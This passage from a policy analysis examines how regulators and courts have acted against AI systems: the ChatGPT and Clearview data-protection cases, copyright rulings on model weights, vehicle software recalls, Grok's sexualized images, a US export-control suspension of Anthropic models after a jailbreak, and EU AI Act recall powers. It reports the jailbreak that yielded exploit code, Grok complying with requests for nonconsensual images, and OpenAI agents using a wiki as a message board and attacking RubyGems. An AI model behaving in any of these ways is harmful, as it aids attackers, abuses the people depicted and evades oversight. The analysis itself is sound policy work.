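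Kakao Pay challenged its own sanctions in court and lost. The Seoul Administrative Court held in June 2026 that users' consent to identity checks and billing did not cover scoring (Sung, 2026, *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay*). Kakao Pay has appealed (Kang, 2026, *Court Ruling Not Yet Finalized*). The lawsuit does not concern the order to Alipay, but if a higher court found the transfers lawful, the reason for destroying the model would largely disappear.

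### Italy: ChatGPT

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation of OpenAI's ChatGPT in March 2023, after a bug showed some users the titles of other people's chats. On March 30 it imposed an emergency restriction on processing the data of people in Italy, and the service went offline there. Twelve days later the Garante agreed to suspend the restriction if OpenAI met nine conditions, most of them by the end of April.

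The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) sets out the conditions and OpenAI's replies. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data in training, let people object to this use, and ask users their age. It also had to let people correct false information that ChatGPT produced about them or, if correction was technically impossible, have their data erased. OpenAI answered that it had added forms for objections and deletion requests and was still researching correction. The Garante did not order OpenAI to delete a model then or later.

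Anyone could check OpenAI's website for the new privacy notice, forms and age question, but a person who submitted the deletion form could not tell whether anything in the model had changed.

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. Of that, €5.68 million was for failing to properly carry out an earlier campaign that had been one of the nine conditions. Most of the rest was for training on personal data without first establishing a legal basis, for poor transparency, and for having no age checks.

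A court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026 without considering whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. Under the regulation's "one-stop shop", a company whose processing affects several EU countries deals with one lead authority, that of the country where it has its main European office. Ireland's authority had recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that office in February 2024, a month after the Garante opened its formal proceedings. The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements that had ended by that date. The court held that the Garante should have handed the whole case to Ireland, and did not rule on OpenAI's nine other objections (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The day after the ruling, the Garante had not decided whether to appeal. It has since temporarily removed the decision from its website.

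The annulled decision was the only final enforcement action in Europe over the launch of generative AI, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The emergency restriction of 2023 seems to have achieved more than the fine, as the paper argues, because OpenAI changed its product within weeks. The judge in Rome noted that any national authority may take urgent provisional measures, even where another authority is in the lead, so a regulator could probably impose a similar restriction again.

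Ireland's authority has also obtained changes without a final decision. In 2024 it went to court to stop the social network X from using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sells police forces a tool for searching them. In 2022 the Italian, French and Greek authorities each fined it €20 million and ordered it to delete its data on people in their countries. The orders covered the photographs and the face templates made from them, but not the face recognition algorithm.

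France's authority, the CNIL, gave Clearview two months to comply, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day late. In May 2023 the CNIL announced a further €5.2 million in penalties because Clearview had sent it no proof of compliance. Clearview's chief executive had said that the company had no business in the EU and could not pick out the data to delete, because a photograph from the internet does not show whether someone is French. The Dutch authority fined Clearview another €30.5 million in 2024 and threatened up to €5.1 million more if the violations continued.

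There seems to be no public evidence that Clearview obeyed any of these orders. Unlike OpenAI, which had customers in Italy to lose, Clearview had no European business that the authorities could shut down.

Deleting every photo of a person from Clearview's database would at least have stopped its tool from identifying them, because the tool works by comparing a new photo with those in the database. A language model's skill at writing exploits doesn't depend on a database in this way.

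### Do weights hold a copy? Munich and London

In November 2025, two courts ruled on the same copyright question within a week of each other. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI over lyrics by nine well-known German authors. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) recounts GEMA's argument that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics and would reproduce large parts of them in response to simple requests.

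The Munich court agreed. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, explains that the court found two acts of copying, one when the model memorized the lyrics and another when it gave them to a user. EU law lets developers copy works for text and data mining, which means analyzing large collections by computer. The court accepted that this exception covers preparing training data, but ruled that it does not cover a model's memorization of a work. It granted GEMA an injunction, information about OpenAI's use of the lyrics, and damages.

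The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. The main remaining copyright issue was whether the finished model was itself an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country.

The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an infringing copy, but only if it contained a copy of a work. According to Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty's UK showdown with Stability AI* (2025), she found that training on Getty's pictures had altered the model's weights, but that the weights had never stored the pictures, only patterns and features learned from them. It made no difference that Stability AI had used infringing copies to make the model. Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement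 and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025) quotes her reasoning that an article "ceases to be an infringing copy once it no longer contains the copy".

The Munich and London rulings are probably closer than The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* suggests when it treats them as direct opposites. The Munich court had seen ChatGPT produce the lyrics, while the London judge found that Stable Diffusion stored none of Getty's pictures. Both findings are consistent with the view that a model contains only the works it can reproduce. The courts also applied different laws to different kinds of model.

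Wyczik argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the Munich court treated an accidental by-product of training as unlawful copying, which stretches the meaning of "reproduction" and undermines the exception for data mining. The objection about data mining has some merit, because a developer cannot know in advance which works a model will memorize. The objection about reproduction is less convincing, because if a short request retrieves most of a song, it is hard to see where the song was if not in the model. The EDPB's test for personal data, which depends on what someone could extract from the model, also fits better with the Munich approach.

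Neither ruling is final. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the German case as pending before the higher regional court. Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports that Getty received permission to appeal on December 16, 2025, and Hogan Lovells lists that appeal as pending too.

### Destroying infringing copies

Copyright law has long allowed courts to have pirated books and records destroyed. Under section 98 of Germany's Copyright Act, a copyright owner can demand the destruction of unlawful copies and of equipment used mainly to make them, unless destruction would be disproportionate. Section 503 of the US Copyright Act lets a court order the destruction of infringing copies and of the "plates, molds, matrices" and other articles used to reproduce them. British courts can order a defendant to hand over infringing copies and can then have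 them destroyed.

Whether these laws apply to a model depends largely on whether its weights contain an unlawful copy of a work, and courts in Munich and London have disagreed about when they do. If a court finds such a copy, it could order the developer to destroy the weights. Even without one, an American court might order the model destroyed as an article for reproducing works.

No court appears to have ordered a developer to destroy a model under data-protection or copyright law. The New York Times requested such an order in its December 2023 complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft. In a 2025 settlement with book authors, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and to destroy the pirated book files it had downloaded, but not to destroy its models.

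The Munich court did not order OpenAI to destroy its models either. Hogan Lovells reports that the court told OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on any infrastructure in Germany. OpenAI could probably comply without changing the weights, by filtering the lyrics out of ChatGPT's answers and running the models on servers in other countries. A court would also find it hard to justify destroying a general-purpose model over a handful of songs.

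### Applying this to a dangerous capability

If the developer in the exploit example obtained all its training data lawfully, neither the GDPR nor copyright law would give a regulator grounds to act, because skill at writing exploits is not information about a person or a copy of anyone's work. On the EDPB's reasoning, the GDPR does not apply to running a model that contains no personal data, however dangerous the model is. The PIPC's argument about root causes would not apply either, because the danger does not come from an unlawful act.

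The Munich court's reasoning would be hard to extend to a capability. The court could compare ChatGPT's answers with the original lyrics, but the ability to write exploits has no original text to compare against. A capability consists of general patterns learned from many sources, and the London judge held that learned patterns are not copies.

The EDPB's test for anonymity is more useful. A regulator could likewise ask what someone with realistic means could still extract from the model by querying it or working directly on the weights. The regulator could require the developer to prove that the removal worked, and could count each passed test as evidence only about the methods tried. The threshold would have to change, though. Requiring an "insignificant" likelihood of extraction makes sense for personal data, because leaking even one person's medical record does harm. But many ordinary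 coding models can write a simple exploit, so a regulator would have to decide how much skill to allow.

The EDPB's approach to proportionality would also apply to dangerous behaviors or capabilities. A regulator could start with restrictions on use, consider whether retraining is feasible, and order the developer to delete the model only if nothing milder would work. It would weigh future danger rather than the gravity of a past infringement.

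The Garante's emergency restriction may be the best procedural model. The regulator stopped the service first, listed its conditions, and let the service return while OpenAI worked through them. This gave OpenAI a strong reason to act quickly, and it didn't depend on what the weights contained. But OpenAI already knew how to meet conditions such as writing a privacy notice and building a web form. It did not know how to make ChatGPT stop saying false things about particular people, and when the Garante asked for this, the company replied that it was still researching the problem. A developer told to remove a capability might well give the same answer.

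## Three cases in which authorities acted on what a deployed system does

The FTC and the data-protection authorities acted mainly because of how companies had obtained their data. Other authorities have acted because of what a deployed system was doing or could do. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has pressed companies to change their driving software. Regulators and courts in several countries demanded changes to xAI's chatbot Grok after people used it to make sexualized images of real women and children. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take two models offline for more than two weeks.

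Each company changed its system, often within weeks. None of them had to remove a capability from a model's weights.

| Case | Who acted, and with what power | What the company changed | Who tested the change | What it cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's rolling stops, 2022 | NHTSA, which can order recalls; Tesla filed this one itself | It switched the function off | No public test | A software update |
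| Tesla's Autopilot, 2023 | NHTSA, after a long investigation; Tesla filed the recall | It added warnings and stricter checks on drivers | NHTSA, after the update | A software update, and more interruptions for drivers |
| Waymo and school buses, 2025 | NHTSA, after opening an investigation; Waymo filed the recall | It made waiting for a school bus more important than keeping out of the way | Waymo; NHTSA is now reviewing the result | A software update |
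| Grok's sexualized images, 2026 | Regulators and courts, mostly under online-safety and consumer law | It restricted image editing by account, type of picture and country | Journalists and campaigners | Temporary blocks in three Asian countries, and the threat of daily penalties in the Netherlands |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | The US Commerce Department, under export-control law | It added a classifier to Fable 5 | Anthropic and a government testing center | About 18 days offline, and more refusals of harmless requests |

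### Recalls of driving software

Under US law, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its cars must report it to NHTSA and recall the cars to fix it free of charge. The fix for a software defect is usually an update sent over the internet, so the car doesn't have to go to a garage. If the manufacturer refuses, NHTSA can determine that the defect exists and order a recall.

NHTSA ordered none of the three recalls. The companies filed them, and two companies used the word "voluntary" or "voluntarily". But each filed after NHTSA had started asking questions, and knew that the agency could go further.

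The simplest case was Tesla's 2022 recall. From October 2020, Tesla deliberately allowed cars with a test version of its Full Self-Driving software to drive through junctions with stop signs on every side without stopping, at up to 5.6 miles an hour. According to Tesla's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a car could do this only if the driver had turned the function on, the car detected no relevant traffic or pedestrians nearby, visibility was good, and no road at the junction had a speed limit above 30 miles an hour.

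NHTSA met Tesla about the function on January 10 and 19, 2022. The day after the second meeting, Tesla decided to disable it in all 53,822 affected cars. Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022) reports that the company knew of no crashes or injuries and that Musk, its chief executive, wrote that "there were no safety issues". If Tesla believed this, it probably announced a safety recall only because it expected to be forced to.

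Tesla could switch off rolling stops because the function had its own setting and a written list of conditions, whereas a language model's skill at writing exploits has no such switch. The filing is still a useful example in one respect, because Tesla also committed to keeping the function disabled in later releases. A provider that updates its model every few weeks would need to make a similar commitment, or the behavior could return in the next version.

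Autopilot was harder to fix because the danger came partly from drivers. The system steers and keeps its distance from other cars, but the driver must keep watching the road. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) counts at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers had apparently misused the system in foreseeable ways. After several meetings with the agency, Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 cars in December 2023. The company did not accept NHTSA's findings about its driver monitoring, according to Electrek (2024), but agreed to make changes.

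In the update, Tesla made the warnings larger and moved them higher on the screen in some models. It checked drivers' attention more strictly just after they turned Autopilot on, and again when they approached traffic lights or stop signs away from highways. Drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings lost Autopilot for a week. Tesla also added an option to start the system with one pull of a lever instead of two, which was meant to make it clearer to drivers whether the car was steering.

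In April 2024, four months after the filing, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Its letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), lists 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. The agency had also tested cars with the driver-facing camera covered, and found no difference in when the warnings began between cars with and without the update. The one-pull option was off by default in cars already on the road. Drivers who turned it on could turn it off again, even while driving.

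Twenty crashes among two million cars do not prove that the update failed, since there might have been more without it. NHTSA therefore demanded Tesla's internal documents, counts of warnings, and the weekly miles driven with Autopilot on, with and without the update. It also asked why Tesla had left other safety updates out of the recall, and planned to examine why the company had adjusted one of the new attention checks after introducing it. A regulator checking a change to an AI model would similarly want to know how often the behavior occurred before and after, how much people used the model in each period, and what the provider had altered since.

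Tesla had installed the update in 2,007,492 cars, or almost 99 percent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That rate is high for a recall, but a car with the update can still fail to keep its driver's attention. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion to its inquiry.

Waymo owns all of its driverless taxis, so it controls them much as a provider controls a hosted model. On September 22, 2025, one of them stopped for a school bus in Atlanta and then drove around it, close to students who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 based on a news report about this one incident (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The agency reasoned that Waymo's cars had probably done this before, since they were driving two million miles a week.

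Waymo traced the behavior to an August update that changed how its software predicts what other road users will do. The cars already had a rule against blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, the software in some cars determined that the car was blocking the school bus and should move. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, says the rule had not caused this behavior before the update. AI providers face the same difficulty when changing one part of a system produces a new behavior elsewhere.

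Waymo sent out a fix between November 5 and 17, so all 3,067 vehicles had the new software before the company filed the recall on December 10. Waymo had validated the fix itself. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the problem and no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations. Five came after a November 5 letter in which Waymo assured the district about its software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those five cars may not yet have received the fix. The district wanted Waymo to stop driving near schools at the start and end of the school day until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

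NHTSA does not seem to have required this, although it would have protected children whether or not the fix worked. Waymo did restrict freeway driving in 2026 while it worked on a separate problem with construction zones, and began to return to freeways on June 25, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*. Restricting a system where it is known to be dangerous gives a company time to find out whether its repair works.

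On January 12, 2026, nearly two months after Waymo finished installing the fix, another of its cars stopped for a school bus in Austin. The car prompted a remote assistant, a person who helps the cars in difficult situations, to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigator, also reports that five human drivers passed the same bus. Even a perfect repair of the August fault would not have prevented the assistant's mistake.

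In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. It covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

Most incidents could fall after the fix even if the cars now pass school buses much less often, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, while NHTSA may have been counting for nearly a year afterwards. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the agency has not published the total and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Without the total and the number of miles driven, outsiders cannot tell whether the rate has fallen.

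NHTSA can learn from others when a fix fails, because school buses carry cameras, police write citations, and parents complain. A language model that helps someone break into a company leaves no comparable evidence, so a regulator could not wait for public reports before checking whether a change had worked.

### Grok's sexualized images

xAI's chatbot Grok is built into the social network X. In late December 2025, users began posting requests for Grok to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis. Most of the people were women, and some were children. Grok often did as asked and posted the result in public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that it had produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days.

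Authorities reacted within days. India's technology ministry gave X 72 hours to report what it was doing about the problem. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on January 10 and 11, 2026, and the Philippines soon followed. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on January 12 under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation on January 14 and then sent xAI a letter demanding that it immediately stop creating and distributing such images. The European Commission opened proceedings on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

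These authorities were concerned with Grok's outputs and how they spread, and mostly let xAI decide how to stop them.

xAI's first response was weak. On January 9 it limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers, but people could still use them free of charge in Grok's separate app. The British government said this simply turned the making of unlawful images into a premium service. On January 14 X announced that Grok's account on the network would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. It also said it would block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal.

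Fewer of these pictures appeared on X, but Grok could still make them. Nine Reuters reporters uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and their colleagues and asked the chatbot for sexualized versions, often warning it that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month. Rival chatbots refused the same kind of request, so a developer can clearly get a chatbot to refuse more of them.

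The two rounds of testing show that the January measures had not stopped the images. xAI had restricted what Grok's public account would do, but the chatbot would still produce similar images in private. The rounds were too small to establish a precise rate, and Reuters could not tell whether the lower figure in the second round reflected a change at xAI.

Malaysia and Indonesia restored access within about three weeks of blocking Grok, after X told them about its new safeguards. Indonesia said it would block the service again if the violations returned. A national block is crude because it also shuts out everyone who uses the chatbot for other purposes, but a government can impose one without understanding how the model works.

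On March 26, 2026, an Amsterdam court went further and ordered xAI and X to stop Grok from making sexualized images of people in the Netherlands without their consent, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day they failed to comply. Offlimits, a Dutch organization that helps victims of online abuse, had sued the companies and shown that Grok could still produce a sexualized image of a real person shortly before the hearing.

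The Dutch order specifies the result and leaves the method to the developer. Anyone with an account can test compliance with the help of a consenting person, which makes the order much easier to enforce than the FTC's deletion clauses. Such an order would be harder to write for exploits, because a criminal and an engineer repairing the flaw may use the same code, while a picture of a real person without clothes is easy to recognize.

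### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

The third case concerned a capability. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, the successor to the Mythos Preview described earlier. Fable went to the public with classifiers and other safeguards that block most cybersecurity work. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its program for defending important software.

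Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak for Fable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the jailbroken model identified several software vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon reported this to Anthropic. The outline of what happened next is clear, but the two sides disagree about what they said to each other.

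- **June 11:** Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*. At least five other companies also contacted the government that evening and the next morning, Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports.
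- **June 12:** Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. the models were offline.
- **June 14 to 16:** Anthropic's senior technical staff met officials in Washington. The talks ended without an agreement.
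- **June 26:** The department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organizations.
- **June 30:** The department withdrew the controls on both models.
- **July 1:** Fable 5 returned worldwide.

The letter required a government license before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not order Anthropic to switch off or alter the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it blocked everyone from using them. It left its other models running.

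### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public account of the government's reasons. He said officials had learned of the jailbreak from a trusted partner of both sides and asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei replied that the risk was not serious and refused, so the government reluctantly imposed the controls. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports this account and a second reason, given by a person familiar with the matter: officials suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

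Trust between the government and Anthropic had been declining for some time. Herrera and Nolan recount a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organizations to a list of Mythos users that the government had already approved. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The company widely named in the press denied any link, and a source close to Anthropic said the lab had cut off the firm's access soon after the government asked. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

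A senior official described Anthropic's response to the jailbreak as "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. On this view, the company had warned that its model was too dangerous for general release, sold it with safeguards, and then treated it as unimportant when someone bypassed them. Officials told reporters that the controls were a last resort, according to Fortune (2026).

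Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export-control bureau, told a congressional committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing center (S&P Global, 2026).

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the procedure. It said that the letter gave no details of the security concern, that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the vulnerabilities in the demonstration were minor and already known. Anthropic argued that probably no provider can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling models over narrow ones would stop nearly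 every new release. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models, through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Anthropic also disputes that it refused to help. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never declined to fix the problem and that the first call included a demand to take the model down but no details. A spokesperson told Albergotti that officials had not raised Chinese access in those conversations.

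The disagreement about the danger is easier to judge than the one about the phone calls. Anthropic later gave other models the tasks in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the report's one exploit demonstration. If these results are right, attackers could already get everything the jailbreak gave them from other sources, and still could after Fable was taken offline.

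Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal to gain from the result. But an outside expert, Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. She thought the report showed the kind of help that defenders need from any AI model. Anthropic had chosen to show her the report, but her reputation does not depend on the company. The government does not appear to have published any contrary evidence.

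The government's broader concern is harder to dismiss. Only safeguards kept Fable's users from one of the world's most capable hacking tools, and officials had just learned that someone had found a way past part of them. They could not know within a day whether the same approach would lead to something worse. A short pause while experts investigated would have been reasonable. It is less clear why the government needed a 90-minute deadline, or a license requirement that shut out allied countries and the company's own staff.

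### What changed before the models came back

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier. When it detects the kind of request described in Amazon's report, it stops Fable from answering, tells the user, and passes the request to a less capable model, Opus 4.8. *Redeploying Fable 5* says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic says Fable may still give some information in a small fraction of cases, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

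The figure applies only to that technique, and Anthropic says that people will probably find others. During the talks, officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible. The officials eventually accepted a fix for the known technique, which was the most that any provider could honestly have promised.

The new classifier made Fable less useful because it blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming and debugging. Anthropic had already set Fable's classifiers to refuse many requests that were probably innocent, so that a jailbreak would have further to go before it reached anything dangerous. Each time Anthropic widens that margin, programmers lose some help, and the company has not said how many more requests Fable now refuses. The regulator in the exploit example hoped to avoid a similar loss of repair skill,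 but here the model keeps the skill and users lose some access to it.

CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and according to Anthropic, its researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". An outside body therefore examined the system, but the public has only Anthropic's summary of its findings. The reported conclusion is also slightly awkward for the government, because the case began when the old safeguards failed.

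The classifier changed who could use the capability but left it in the weights. Approved users of Mythos 5 went back to finding and exploiting vulnerabilities with the same underlying model. Nobody in the negotiations seems to have proposed retraining the model to remove the capability, and American defenders would have lost a valuable tool if Anthropic had done so.

Anthropic also committed to give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards when these matter for national security, and to lend the testers technical staff and computing power. It promised to tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks, share its new safeguards for testing, and monitor the main jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock. It is also drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

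These promises appear in a company's announcement, with no published deadline, penalty or inspector. Even Everalbum, which made a photo app, had to accept 20 years of supervision. The government has leverage over Anthropic because it could impose the controls again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that this possibility would create uncertainty around the company's planned stock-market listing. That gives Anthropic a powerful incentive, but one that depends on the attention and goodwill of whoever is in office.

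The Garante had given OpenAI written conditions, but the Commerce Department's letter did not list the repairs it wanted, so Anthropic had to find out in meetings what would satisfy the department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Other developers could not learn from this how good their own safeguards need to be.

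### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The Commerce Department relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it tell a company that it needs a license when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, finds no precedent for using these powers against every foreign person.

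The more basic problem is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses Fable, since the weights stay on the server. Mayer Brown cites three opinions from 2009 to 2014 in which the department's export-control bureau treated remote use of software as outside its rules if the company transfers no technology or source code. Congress is also considering a bill that would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests many lawmakers think it lacks that power now.

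The department could answer that access to a model gives away more than access to ordinary software. A foreign company can use enough questions and answers to train its own model to imitate the original, a method known as distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, because people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with great effort, and the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States still exclude finished programs. The essay accepts that giving a foreign employee the weights themselves would probably count as a release.

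This seems right as a reading of the existing rules, which the department wrote for blueprints and code. It is less satisfying as policy, because a foreign intelligence service that can use a hosted model to write exploits may not need the weights.

Kessler told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the letter as they would a license application, and that the law did not require them to. Members of both parties questioned the bureau's approach. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy in private letters to individual companies.

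Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the directive struck down, arguing among other things that it exceeded the department's authority. The department withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the court with little reason to rule. The authority used to take Fable offline therefore remains untested in court. Kessler said companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate before a release.

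## Which laws would allow an order against a capability

The US Commerce Department took Fable offline under rules that it had written for blueprints and code. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive body, a power that fits AI models much better. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce that article against providers of general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission can act because a model is dangerous, even if the provider built it from lawful data and deceived nobody.

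### What the Commission can demand under Article 93

The text, on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, lets the Commission request that a provider:

- meet its duties under Articles 53 and 54, which mostly concern paperwork such as technical documentation and a summary of the training data
- "implement mitigation measures" against a serious risk
- restrict the model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it

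The Commission can fine a provider that ignores one of its requests. Withdrawal stops further supply of a model, while a recall also takes it back from people who have it, or disables it for them. For a hosted model, the two have much the same effect, because the provider can cut everyone off at once. A recall of an open-weight model would depend on people deleting their own copies.

The Commission can request mitigation measures only after it has evaluated the model under Article 92 and found "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable models and could significantly affect the EU market, either through a model's reach or through harm to interests such as public health, security or fundamental rights. A leading model's skill at writing exploits could qualify, since the Act's recitals give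 offensive cyber capabilities as an example, but a small model's ability to write simple exploits probably would not.

The article attaches no such condition to the harsher measures. The Commission may restrict, withdraw or recall a model wherever this is "necessary and appropriate", so under the text it needs less evidence to remove a model from the market than to have it repaired. In practice, a court would expect the Commission to explain why a repair was not enough, and an evaluation would be the obvious way to do so.

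The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting any measure. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the case. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to EU competition law, under which a company can end an investigation by promising to change its conduct, without any finding that it broke the law.

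The Commission's power to make a provider's promises binding may be the most useful part of the article for a regulator that wants a capability removed. The provider knows its model better than the regulator does and can propose a method it believes will work. Anthropic's promises to the US government after the Fable suspension had no legal force, whereas the Commission could have issued a decision making similar promises binding.

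### Whether "mitigation measures" could include removal

The Act does not define mitigation measures, and Article 93 does not limit them to safeguards around a model. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others have signed, lists examples such as filtering training data, training a model to refuse some requests, and filtering its inputs and outputs. The first two affect the model's weights, so the Commission could probably also request unlearning or retraining.

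Proportionality is a bigger obstacle. Under this principle of EU law, an authority that can choose between several suitable measures must choose the least burdensome. Suppose the AI Office's testers get past the classifier in the exploit example and obtain working exploits. The provider offers a better classifier, and the testers get past that one too. The Commission could then argue that safeguards have failed, but the provider could still propose limiting the model to customers whose identity it has checked. This would cost the provider less than retraining and keep the model's repair skill intact.

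For a hosted model, therefore, removal would rarely be the mildest measure that works. The case for removal is much stronger with an open-weight model because users can switch off its safeguards, but a request would not affect copies already downloaded.

The Commission's power also covers only the EU market. A provider could offer a weakened version of its model there and the original elsewhere, or leave the EU. Article 93 would not require providers to change a model for everyone, though some might do so because retraining it for one region is expensive.

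### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission does not appear to have requested any measure under Article 93 so far. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall") that the AI Office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 providers in late August 2026. Most went to companies not yet in informal contact with the office. Some concerned safety and security, others copyright and transparency.

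On September 11, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier responded to questions about incidents with OpenAI's agents by saying that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". OpenAI had confirmed a few days earlier that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board, and researchers had just published an account of an attack by the agents on RubyGems, a library of open-source software. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in public in connection with specific incidents.

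A recall still seems unlikely in the near future. The European Commission's FAQ *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls informal compliance talks "a first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. The AI Office may also lack the staff for a contested case. In May 2026, Christoph described it as significantly underresourced and cited a recommendation that it have at least 160 staff supervising these models by 2030. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, providers of models on the market before August 2, 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

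### A ban on tools for sexualized images

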